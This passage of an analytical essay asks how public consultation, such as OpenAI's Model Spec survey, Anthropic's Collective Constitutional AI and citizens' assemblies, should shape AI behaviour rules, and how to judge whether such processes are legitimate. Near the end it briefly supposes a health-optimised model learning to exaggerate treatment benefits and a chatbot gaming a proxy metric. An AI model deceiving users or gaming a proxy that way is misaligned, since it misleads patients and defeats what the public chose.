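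Two survey experiments in Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* support the more pessimistic view. Respondents found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for the idea that citizens would rather have very little to do with political decisions. That seems to go too far, because people may want a vote and still dislike being outvoted.

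### Losing to a crowd on a screen

The Swedish and Dutch experiments compared familiar institutions. Researchers have since begun to test processes in which AI systems interview people, display their views or speak for them.

Fulay and colleagues, whose experiment with 181 people came up earlier, studied what helps losers accept a decision. They recruited crowdworkers in the United States to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones. Every participant lost, so winning could not have raised anyone's ratings.

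The researchers varied two things independently, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display that placed other people along a scale of predicted support for each proposal, and they could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. One group had both, and another voted without either.

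The table shows how much the other three groups differed from the group that had neither, in standard deviations, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, politics and initial opinions.

| | Feeling heard | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to abide by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview only | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Display only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Interview and display | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

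The interview made people feel heard but did not significantly increase their trust or their willingness to comply with the decisions. The display, which gave people no extra chance to speak, clearly increased trust. It may also have made them somewhat more willing to comply, but this effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

The combination did less for trust than the display alone. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and reacted more strongly when they lost. This resembles the frustration effect Folger described, but the explanation is tentative because the groups were small.

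The experiment measured how much influence participants felt they had. Participants had no actual influence, because the researchers had fixed each result in advance to oppose the participant's vote. The researchers also chose which people appeared in the display so that the crowd seemed to support that result. The crowd's average predicted support for a $30 minimum wage was 41 out of 100 in the display shown to people who wanted it, and 63 in the display shown to people who opposed it.

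This design was reasonable because it gave every participant the experience of losing, but it also means that the display increased people's trust in votes that had not produced the results they saw. People who saw the display rated their understanding of how the decisions were made 0.77 standard deviations higher, although the explanation it gave was false. A developer could use an honest display to explain a real decision, but the ratings alone would not show whether a display was honest.

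In follow-up interviews, one participant gave an example of path C, admitting that a win would have shown that somebody had listened and that a loss would have felt like being ignored.

### When an AI agent does the talking

Anthis and colleagues had 746 people each try three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order. In one, direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public while another AI system drafted the budget. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for him or her. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and four simulated people, then set the budget alone.

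At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process out of 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. On these ratings, expressed in standard deviations, the agents closed about 58% of the satisfaction gap. The 68% quoted earlier comes from a different questionnaire, which participants answered after each process. On ratings given while a process was still under way, the agents closed only 40% of the gap.

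Some of these preferences may reflect the budgets people got rather than how the process treated them. Participants whose agents were less cooperative, and so tended to push harder, liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion, than the average participant did. They may have liked having a determined advocate, or they may have got a budget closer to their own. The survey measured satisfaction with the outcome and with the process separately, but the main comparisons do not separate the two.

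The survey also asked people how much influence they felt they had over the outcome. Anthis and colleagues report actual influence only for simulated people, not for the 746 human participants. In one experiment with 6,000 simulated deliberations, the final budget averaged 75 out of 100 for similarity to a simulated person's wishes. Budgets from groups that the person had not joined averaged 69, so taking part brought the budget about 6 points closer.

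### Separating winners from losers

A raw satisfaction score depends on both how many people got what they wanted and how those who did and those who didn't felt about the way the decision was made. A scheme can therefore score well because its organisers asked a question on which most people already agreed.

Suppose a developer runs two exercises with 100 people each. In the first, staff alone decide that a chatbot should tell users with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, a rule 90 of the 100 people wanted. In the second, a panel hears evidence and votes 52 to 48 that the chatbot should refer questions about medicine doses to a pharmacist. Ana, the panellist with epilepsy, is among the 48. Everyone then rates their satisfaction from 0 to 100. The ratings below are invented, but the panel's advantage among winners and losers is about the size of the referendum's effect on perceived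 fairness in the begging experiment.

| | Staff decide | Panel votes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from winners | 70 (90 people) | 75 (52 people) |
| Average rating from losers | 30 (10 people) | 50 (48 people) |
| Raw average | 66 | 63 |
| Winner–loser gap | 40 | 25 |
| Average if half had won | 50 | 62.5 |

The staff lead by three points in the raw averages, even though winners and losers alike rated the panel more highly. The staff's only advantage was a question on which nearly everyone agreed. The last row removes that advantage by giving winners and losers the same weight in both exercises, and the panel then leads by 12.5 points. The panel's lead would be between 5 and 20 points for any mix of winners and losers that was the same in both exercises.

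The calculation assumes that losing feels much the same in both exercises, which might not be true. The ten people who lost to the staff hold an unusual opinion about chest pain and may be unlike Ana in other ways. A better test would use one question, such as the one about doses, and randomly assign people to a panel vote or a staff decision.

The developer would also have to record what people wanted before they learned the result. Anthis and colleagues did this by asking each participant for a preferred budget before every process began, so they could compare the ratings of people whose wishes the final budget closely matched with the ratings of people it disappointed. The earlier preference is the right one to use because participants moved an average of 15 percentage points of their own budgets during direct discussion and 14 when an agent represented them. If a participant's later preference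 was close to the group's budget, either one may have shifted towards the other.

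## When AI companies asked the public, what changed in the model?

The public influenced a model if the model would have behaved differently had the public said something else. Testing this directly would require training a second model on different answers. Outsiders usually have to compare what participants asked for with what the company then did, which can make participants look more influential than they were.

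Most of Ana's panel might want a chatbot to refer questions about medicine doses to a pharmacist when the company's rules already require this. The company could then truthfully report that the public agrees with it, but the panel may have changed nothing. The same is true if the panel supports a change the company was already planning.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from an unchanged text that a panel had no influence. The company might have been about to drop a rule and kept it because the panel defended it.

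### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people for the exercise it published in August 2025. They lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50, and about a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants ranked four possible replies to each invented user request from best to worst, without reading the Model Spec itself. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, lists the parts of the Spec that supplied the topics, including the rules on fairness, empathy, erotica and targeted political manipulation. One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Another came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 requests,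 gave reasons for their rankings and rated suggested criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10. They could also add their own criteria.

Most people probably find it easier to judge a reply than a long policy document, which is an advantage of this design. However, it also meant that OpenAI chose the subjects. Participants could object to how a model handled basic income, but they had no obvious way to propose a rule on something the Spec left out.

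To compare the rankings with its rules, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model that ranks the same four replies according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the Ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

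The 80% agreement is easy to overinterpret. Four replies make six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, the Ranker and a typical participant put about five of the six in the same order. Someone ranking at random would match the Ranker on three, on average. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model behind the Ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Spec. A different model might also interpret the Spec differently. Even 100% agreement would not be evidence that the participants had influenced the model.

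Some of the agreement might come from earlier consultation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February release, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that these pilots, though not representative, had already influenced some of the rules. If so, participants in the later survey were partly agreeing with people like themselves. We can't tell from the 80% figure whether this happened or OpenAI's staff guessed public opinion well.

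### From rankings to amendments

OpenAI then looked at the biggest gaps between participants and the Ranker, and tried two ways of turning them into amendments.

The first was fully automated. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and used the Ranker to test them. Suppose participants liked a reply that contained a speech for a named candidate, but the Ranker put it last. The model might add a sentence to the Spec that allows such speeches. If the Ranker then put the reply first when given the amended Spec, agreement would rise and the amendment would be kept. OpenAI tried this with large batches of conversations and with one conversation at a time, and the two approaches produced substantially overlapping proposals.

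In the second method, a researcher read participants' preferences as a whole and drafted amendments. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or did not address each amendment. With this method, OpenAI inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But the second method takes more human work, and OpenAI expects it to scale poorly to more participants.

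Both methods infer a general rule from opinions about particular replies. Someone who ranks a blunt reply about basic income first may want blunt answers on economics, or on everything, or may have liked the statistics in that reply. OpenAI says that to be certain, it would have to go back and ask people about the proposed change. It did not do this with its final proposals, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

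OpenAI did go back to many of the same people, but for another purpose. Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank fresh replies to 140 of the requests, to test whether the criteria people had written could predict which replies people would prefer. They did to some extent, with the higher-scoring reply winning a little over 60% of comparisons. The returning participants could presumably also have read a proposed amendment and said whether it was what they had meant.

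OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Staff weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not reveal. The research team kept rewriting the proposals during the review. Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, while others were changes of principle.

OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. Rules near the bottom are defaults, which users can override by asking for something else. So the survey gave participants the least influence over the rules at the top, which users cannot override.

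### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarizes the announcement in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). The summary describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

One adopted change concerned political content. The old wording allowed general persuasive content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Under the same condition, the new wording allows content for an unspecified or broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign. Under the old rule, a cautious model might have written an essay on tax policy but refused to write a speech for a candidate. The new rule clearly allows the speech. OwnYourAI calls this one of the adopted changes, so there may have been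 others.

The first change OpenAI refused also concerned politics. Many participants wanted the model to produce more tailored political content, but OpenAI kept its ban because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. This matched OpenAI's intentions, but the company delayed it to do more research and product work first.

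OpenAI (2025) released a later version of the Model Spec on 27 October, two months after the announcement. The table compares that version with what came up in the survey.

| Subject | What came up in the survey | OpenAI's response in August | The Spec in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Participants' rankings differed from the Ranker's | Adopted a clarification | Contains the new wording almost word for word |
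| Tailored political content | Many wanted more of it | Refused | Still forbids it |
| Erotica for adults | A large share supported it | Deferred | Still forbids it, with exceptions such as scientific or artistic contexts |
| Indirect signs of suicidal intent | A researcher inferred that participants wanted the model to notice them | Unclear | Tells the model to respond to them |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | Participants' rankings differed from the Ranker's | Unclear | Includes an example that allows it |

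The first row is the best evidence that the survey changed something. The wording OpenAI had announced appeared in the published rules, and OpenAI attributes the change to the survey. But the change is modest, and OpenAI defines a clarification as a change that gives participants what the Spec already intended.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because neither passage mentions the survey. Under the October text, the model should offer support when the context strongly suggests that someone's life is at risk, even if the person has not said so. In its example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The survey may have prompted this passage, but the same section covers delusions and mania, so it may be part of wider work on mental health. In the example on pseudoscience, the model writes a paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans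 people.

OpenAI's decision on erotica shows how a company can come to share the public's view without having been influenced by it. By mid-October, about seven weeks after the deferral, OpenAI had said that it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how the company's chief executive defended the decision against critics. The Model Spec says that many users and developers had already expressed support for a "grown-up mode" after its first version came out in May 2024, and that OpenAI was exploring how to provide one. The survey might have strengthened the case or brought the decision forward, and a participant who had asked for this might reasonably have felt listened to, but OpenAI would probably have made the same decision anyway.

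Both refusals fit OpenAI's warning about high-level rules. In the October version, the ban on targeted political manipulation is a "root" rule, which nobody can override in a conversation. The rule on erotica is one level down, and only OpenAI can override it. The clarification that OpenAI adopted is in the same section as the ban on political manipulation, so participants got a root rule clarified but not relaxed.

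### From the Spec to the model

A new sentence in the Spec might not change the model at all. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that the text should stay close to what its models already do or what it has firm plans to do. Much of the writing restates existing work on safety and behaviour in simpler words, so a new rule may record a decision that staff had already made. To find out whether the political clarification changed ChatGPT, someone would have to compare its replies to the disputed requests before and after the amendment, and rule out other changes in training between the two dates.

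Outsiders can test how much participants influenced the draft amendments, because OpenAI released the survey data. They could reverse some participants' rankings, rerun the automated drafting and see whether it proposed different amendments. But they can't rerun the internal review, in which OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt.

In January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues released a larger resource, with 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria for judging replies. The criteria show why participants preferred one reply to another. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives. For the request about a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, for example, participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The shorter version includes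 neither, and instead has criteria for challenging sexist stereotypes and warning of the legal risks.

This resource could help researchers find gaps between public opinion and a model's behaviour, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to closing them. Each example carries a notice that the criteria reflect participants' views, not OpenAI's, and refers readers to the Model Spec for the company's position.

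### Anthropic's two constitutions

An older experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing influence directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, trained a model on the public's rules and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's.

About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, took part through Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions. They voted agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could submit their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorts voters into opinion groups, and the researchers favoured statements that had support across the groups.

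The organisers made many choices themselves. They wrote the first statements for people to vote on and removed submissions that were hateful, irrelevant or duplicates. They also decided how much agreement a statement needed, merged similar ideas and rewrote the results as instructions for comparing two replies, which the training method required. For example, "The AI should be accessible to people with disabilities" would have to become something like "choose the reply that is more accessible to people with disabilities". Other organisers might have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

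The public constitution and Anthropic's own shared roughly half of their ideas and values. The public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and compared them:

- On tests of language understanding and mathematics, the two models performed about equally well.
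- People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless.
- The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age, disability and religion, in a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open.
- In a comparison with opinion surveys, the two models reflected similar political views.
- When a request raised a contentious subject, the public model tended to recast the matter in a positive way where the other model refused.

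These results are better evidence that a model changed than an amended document would be. They show that replacing the company's constitution with the public's changed the model, mainly in its bias, without visibly reducing its ability. They do not show which opinions caused the difference, because the constitutions also differed in phrasing and emphasis, partly because of the organisers' editing. A closer test of the public's influence would apply the same editing process to two different sets of public votes.

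Anthropic took at least one idea from the exercise for its commercial model, though it did not replace that model with the public one. According to the model card for Claude 3, a technical description published with the model in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, based on its research with the public. This is an unusually clear link between a public exercise and a model that people used. However, Anthropic still chose which principle to take, and the model card includes no measurement of the principle's effect.

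Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, was the main author of the constitution that the company published in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher at the company, wrote significant parts. Anthropic says that it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but it does not mention a public vote or a panel with power over the text. The new constitution also replaced a list of separate principles with long explanations of how Claude should think and why. These explanations may guide Claude better, but they make it harder to trace a single contribution from the public.

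### How governments treat citizens' proposals

Governments have asked citizens for proposals much more often than AI companies have, and their record suggests which proposals tend to be carried out. In *Cherry-picking Participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory exercises run by Spanish local governments to see whether the authorities carried out, altered or rejected each one. Proposals were more likely to be carried out when they were cheap, didn't challenge existing policy and had support within the local government. Proposals from participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the public money, also fared better than those from other kinds of exercise.

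OpenAI's decisions look similar. It adopted an easy clarification that left the policy in place, refused a change that challenged the policy, and postponed one that required new safeguards. Three decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI may have been right about each. But the Spanish study is a reason not to judge the public's influence by the share of proposals that an organiser adopts. An authority could adopt nine proposals in ten by accepting the easy ones, which it might have carried out anyway, and refusing the one that would have changed its plans.

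Even counting how many proposals were adopted is difficult, as it was with the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. In 2019 and 2020, 150 people drawn by lot spent months working out how France could cut its emissions fairly, and they produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. When the members reported, he rejected three outright, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. The government and parliament then weakened others. The members had wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

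The government could count the flight ban as an adopted proposal even if a member counted it as refused. When the members met in early 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. The convention may have had more influence than that score suggests, because even a weak ban on short flights can be a large change if there would otherwise have been no ban. The members were instead comparing the result with what the president had promised them, which is equally reasonable.

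### Should the company have the last word?

OpenAI's main argument for reviewing the public's proposals is that participants saw one conversation at a time and could not see the effects of applying the same rule to millions of people. The Model Spec gives the example of a 41-year-old man with two young daughters who says he is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks the model to change his mind. Someone who sees only this request may think it would be patronising to refuse an adult who wants his beliefs tested. OpenAI has the model give him general arguments for the other candidate, but no appeal tailored to him, because the model can't tell who is typing. If it wrote tailored appeals for anyone who claimed to want one, people could get propaganda aimed at a neighbour by pretending to be the neighbour.

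Similar problems arise with erotica. Participants judged the replies without having to consider children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Survey results also don't exempt a company from the law. And a reasonable proposal can be impossible to carry out. For example, a rule that depends on the user's intent is of little use if the model can't reliably infer that intent.

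These are strong reasons for somebody to examine a proposal's wider effects before a company adopts it, but weaker reasons for leaving that examination entirely to the company. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A review that protects voters from manipulation therefore also protects the company's interests, and outsiders who see only the decision cannot tell which consideration settled it. The two may well favor the same decision on tailored political content, but they are more likely to conflict over a rule that would drive customers away.

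OpenAI could also have explained the neighbour problem to participants and asked them again about tailored political content. If most had changed their minds, OpenAI would have had nothing to overrule. Otherwise, it could still have refused, but it would have been overruling an informed opinion. OpenAI partly agrees. It says that it needs more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes, and that people need more context and time than the survey gave them.

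Critics of public consultation often call it token participation, meaning that an organisation collects people's views for appearances and keeps all the power. The idea goes back to Sherry Arnstein, a former US government official, who in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked ways of involving the public by how much power they gave people. She classed consultation on its own as tokenism because it didn't assure people that anyone would act on their views.

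By Arnstein's standard, the OpenAI survey was token participation, because participants could not make the company do anything. That criticism is fair about power but seems too harsh for the exercise as a whole. OpenAI changed a rule, gave reasons for its refusals, released the data and admitted that so much automation might not offer enough legitimacy. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to publish a list of popular proposals it had turned down. Participants in the 2023 experiment also lacked power, because Anthropic could use as much or as little of the public constitution as it liked.

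Some people want to move these decisions out of the companies. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), Aviv Ovadya argues for representative deliberations, in which people chosen by lot learn about an issue and then make recommendations or decisions. Outside organisations could run them, so the developer would not have to choose the questions, brief the participants and interpret the answers itself. Such deliberations would answer several objections to OpenAI's survey, because participants would have time to hear about impersonation and children's safety and could approve the final wording.

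But independence alone would not give an assembly influence. The French convention had months of expert evidence and a president's public promise, and its members were still disappointed. An assembly on AI would need some power over the developer, such as a contract or law requiring the company to adopt certain recommendations or explain each refusal by a fixed date. It would also need to explain convincingly whom it represented, because a thousand people in one country have a weak claim to write the rules for a chatbot's users everywhere else.

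## What makes an outcome good when people disagree about values?

Suppose an assembly did have power over a developer, and a good claim to represent a chatbot's users everywhere. It hears the evidence and votes that the chatbot should never state a medicine dose. Ana, the panellist with epilepsy, thinks this is a mistake. Another member replies that the decision can't be mistaken, because people weigh safety and independence differently and only a fair vote can settle the matter. If that member is right, a good outcome is whatever a fair vote produces, and an evaluator can check only whether the vote was fair.

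### A cake, a trial and a bet

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

If people want to share a cake equally, they can have the person who cuts it take the last slice. That person will cut equal slices, since the others would take any larger ones. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because equal shares are the right result however the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to produce them.

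A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant only if he or she committed the crime, but no procedure guarantees this, so an honest court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

Fair betting is a case of pure procedural justice. If people gamble willingly, on fair terms and without cheating, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it turns out to be. No particular distribution was right beforehand. We can tell whether the final distribution is fair only by finding out whether the bets took place and were honest, not by looking at who has the money.

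An evaluator can find out which case a decision resembles by asking whether a well-run procedure could still have given the wrong answer. It could have with the ban on stating doses. Most people who voted for the ban presumably wanted to prevent overdoses, so they were aiming at something outside the vote, as a jury is. If parents began to guess and more children took too much, those voters would have reason to think the ban had failed, even though the votes were counted correctly.

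Other choices are more like the bet. If a panel votes that a chatbot should address strangers formally, it is hard to see what mistake it could have made. Kazeev and Phan make a similar distinction. They would let AI systems adapt to local conventions and to disagreements such as growth versus conservation, where no external test makes one side correct, but not to a local belief that bribery is fine. A single model spec can contain both kinds of question, so an evaluator has to sort its rules by kind before judging them.

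### Is a fair procedure enough?

Pure proceduralists treat political decisions like the bet. They think a fair procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate, so nobody has to show that the decision was also good. This view is attractive when people disagree about values, because they can accept a decision without agreeing on what a good one would be.

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) that flipping a coin is also fair. A coin flip favours nobody, yet few people would use one to decide whether chatbots should state medicine doses. Estlund concludes that a vote must have some merit besides fairness if it gives people a strong moral reason to obey the result.

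A proceduralist might answer that citizens discuss their reasons before they vote. Estlund therefore imagines an assembly that gives every argument a fair hearing, then picks at random from the options that still have supporters. An option with two supporters has the same chance as one with ninety. If this seems a poor way to decide, unfairness can't be the reason. If discussion matters because it helps the better reasons win, "better" already refers to a standard outside the procedure.

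A simpler reply is that a vote, unlike a coin toss, tends to select what most people think best. One can value this without believing that majorities are wise. This seems to me a good explanation of why we prefer votes to coin tosses, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that only fairness matters, because they are counting a result as better when it satisfies more people.

Fairness may not require equal chances. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The talk's account would give Ana's need for her tablets more weight than a stranger's idle curiosity about them. But someone must judge how strong each claim is, which takes more than a fair procedure.

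Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defends proceduralism differently. She counts a decision as legitimate if the process that produced it was politically and epistemically fair. Epistemic fairness is roughly fairness in how people contribute knowledge and arguments. She thinks this test needs no independent standard for good outcomes. A panel that dismissed Ana's experience could fail it even before anyone knew whether patients had been harmed. Her view runs into difficulty when a panel listens to everyone and its rule still goes badly. The members could hold another fair discussion, but they would need a reason to reopen the question, and the obvious reason is that patients were poisoned.

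### Judging procedures by their results

Instrumentalists think that procedures are justified by their results. Richard Arneson, a leading instrumentalist philosopher, holds that nobody has a right to a share of political power except insofar as their having it does good. The two managers who wrote a sound rule on chest pain over lunch were wrong to announce it as the public's choice, but an instrumentalist would not object to their deciding alone if managers like them reliably wrote better rules than any panel could.

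An instrumentalist can also favour public participation. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine two arguments for this. One is that people know their own interests better than experts do, although they sometimes seem to vote against those interests. The other relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns votes between a right and a wrong option. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so a large group can be much less accurate than a single voter.

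The theorem's assumptions rarely hold. One is that votes are independent, but panellists who have heard the same persuasive speaker are likely to make the same mistake. Another is that a right answer exists, and many people who favour a public vote are unsure that one does. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could use the theorem as well.

Instrumentalism has a further problem when people disagree about which results are good, because anyone who judges the results by their own standard puts their judgement above everyone else's. Thomas Christiano's argument from public equality starts from this problem. In *The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that because people disagree, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests, each person needs to be able to see that society treats them as an equal. An equal vote makes this visible in a way that rule by people who claim to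 know better does not, even if they do know better. Estlund observes that one can argue from the intrinsic value of an equal role without claiming that the decisions will be good, and he counts this as an advantage.

Christiano's argument gives a better explanation than Arneson's of why the managers' lunch was objectionable. It also limits what a majority may do, since a vote to take away some people's basic rights would publicly treat them as inferiors. It is less helpful for judging the ban on stating doses, which might harm children even though it applies to everyone and doesn't treat anyone as inferior.

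Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, holds that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that, in terms all reasonable citizens could accept, tends to get things right more often than chance and better than the alternatives. Similarly, an honest court's verdict has authority even when it is mistaken, but we wouldn't respect a court that decided by flipping a coin.

This lets Estlund avoid what he calls a correctness theory, under which a decision is legitimate only if it is right. Under such a theory, nearly half the voters might think a close decision was wrong and therefore not binding. Rousseau's solution was for outvoted citizens to conclude they had been mistaken, but Estlund doesn't ask this of them. He also rejects rule by experts, because even if some people know better, others can reasonably refuse to surrender their moral judgement to them.

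I find Estlund's position the most useful of these for an evaluator, because it allows the ban on doses to be legitimate but wrong, and the managers' rule to be right but illegitimate. Its weakness is that someone has to show the procedure does better than chance. For public panels on AI behaviour, that would require a record of past decisions and a standard for judging them.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

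Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought this debate into AI research. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles for AI, which people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of the true moral principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse.

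In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two familiar targets, making AI follow human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several people are involved. For example, a chatbot that drafts a landlord's letter to a tenant may help one of them while harming the other. They also argue that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They propose that models should instead follow principles produced by fair processes. On this account, a model that did exactly what its user wanted could still be misaligned if it treated somebody else's claim unfairly.

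They worry partly that developers who choose a moral scheme alone may impose it on others. Steingrüber and Baum argue that whether this happens depends on the available alternatives. If an AI assistant refuses to buy you meat, it coerces you only if you cannot easily buy the meat yourself or use another assistant. A market with several differently aligned assistants might therefore prevent coercion without a vote. This would help Ana, who could switch to a chatbot that states doses, but not the tenant, who has no say in which chatbot the landlord uses.

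Today's training methods don't supply the fair process that Gabriel and Keeling want. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that RLHF, constitutional training and crowdsourcing moral judgements can look democratic, but give people who reasonably disagree no good reason to accept the results. Steingrüber and Baum think this confuses choosing rules with building them into a model. These methods do the second, and the rules could come from either experts or the public. They are right about the methods, but a company that hires annotators without asking whose judgements it should use has still chosen whose judgements to use.

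The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that even a fair process that everyone accepts would mainly settle who has authority. Developers would still have to train the model on an imperfect substitute for what people chose, and the public might be unable to check the result. Suppose an assembly votes to discourage dangerous self-treatment, and the developer trains the chatbot to recommend a pharmacist as often as possible. The chatbot could score perfectly while sending Ana to a pharmacy that is closed on Sundays.

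The chosen principles also need interpreting. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of preference-labelling data, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. For example, "protect users from harm" and "respect their choices" can call for different answers when someone asks about a dose. After its release, the model resolves such conflicts case by case as it answers, and a test on a fixed set of older answers may miss how it does so.

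Kazeev and Phan warn that majorities can endorse bad norms, and this applies to fair processes too. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Given the second figure, a worldwide vote might well reject physical punishment, but in some countries most adults think it is necessary, and a national vote there could endorse it.

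Ahn defends the converse, that a correct outcome is still unjust if the process was unfair. The two claims are compatible, and one can emphasize fair process and still care about results. Gabriel has argued elsewhere that where norms of justice apply to AI, systems must also support citizens' rights and promote substantively fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

### Standards an evaluator can use

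An evaluator needs a more definite standard than "good" to judge the result. The table shows how five possible standards apply to a rule about stating medicine doses.

| Standard | What to check | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and harm floors | Does the chatbot ever withhold urgent help or contribute to serious harm? | Some rights and harms matter whatever the majority wants |
| Factual accuracy | Are the doses and warnings correct? | The question has a factual answer that someone can check |
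| Measured welfare | How many poisonings and untreated illnesses follow? | We know which effects count, for whom and over what period |
| Endorsement after reflection | Do people still support the rule once they understand its effects? | Reflection improves people's judgement |
| Judgement by non-participants | Do informed outsiders think the rule is good? | Outsiders are less biased and know enough |

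Accuracy is the easiest standard to defend, but it applies to the fewest questions. Kazeev and Phan suggest testing whether a model's confidence matches its record. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Such tests can't determine whether the chatbot should state a dose at all.

Measured welfare covers more, but taken alone it can justify deception. Kazeev and Phan note that patients are more likely to keep taking a treatment if they overestimate how well it works. A model trained only to improve health might therefore learn to exaggerate. They would make honesty a floor, so that no benefit, however large, could justify pursuing good results dishonestly.

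Floors can be criticized for reflecting one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness comes from a tradition. They reply that each part can be tested by something other than its popularity, whereas views on gender roles cannot. This reply seems weak to me, because a value can be easy to test and still not deserve enforcement, as with a strict dress code. Their better argument is that people need accurate information, competent help and predictable rules for almost any goal. They concede that the case for honesty is less certain, since people might, on reflection, welcome some well-meant lies.

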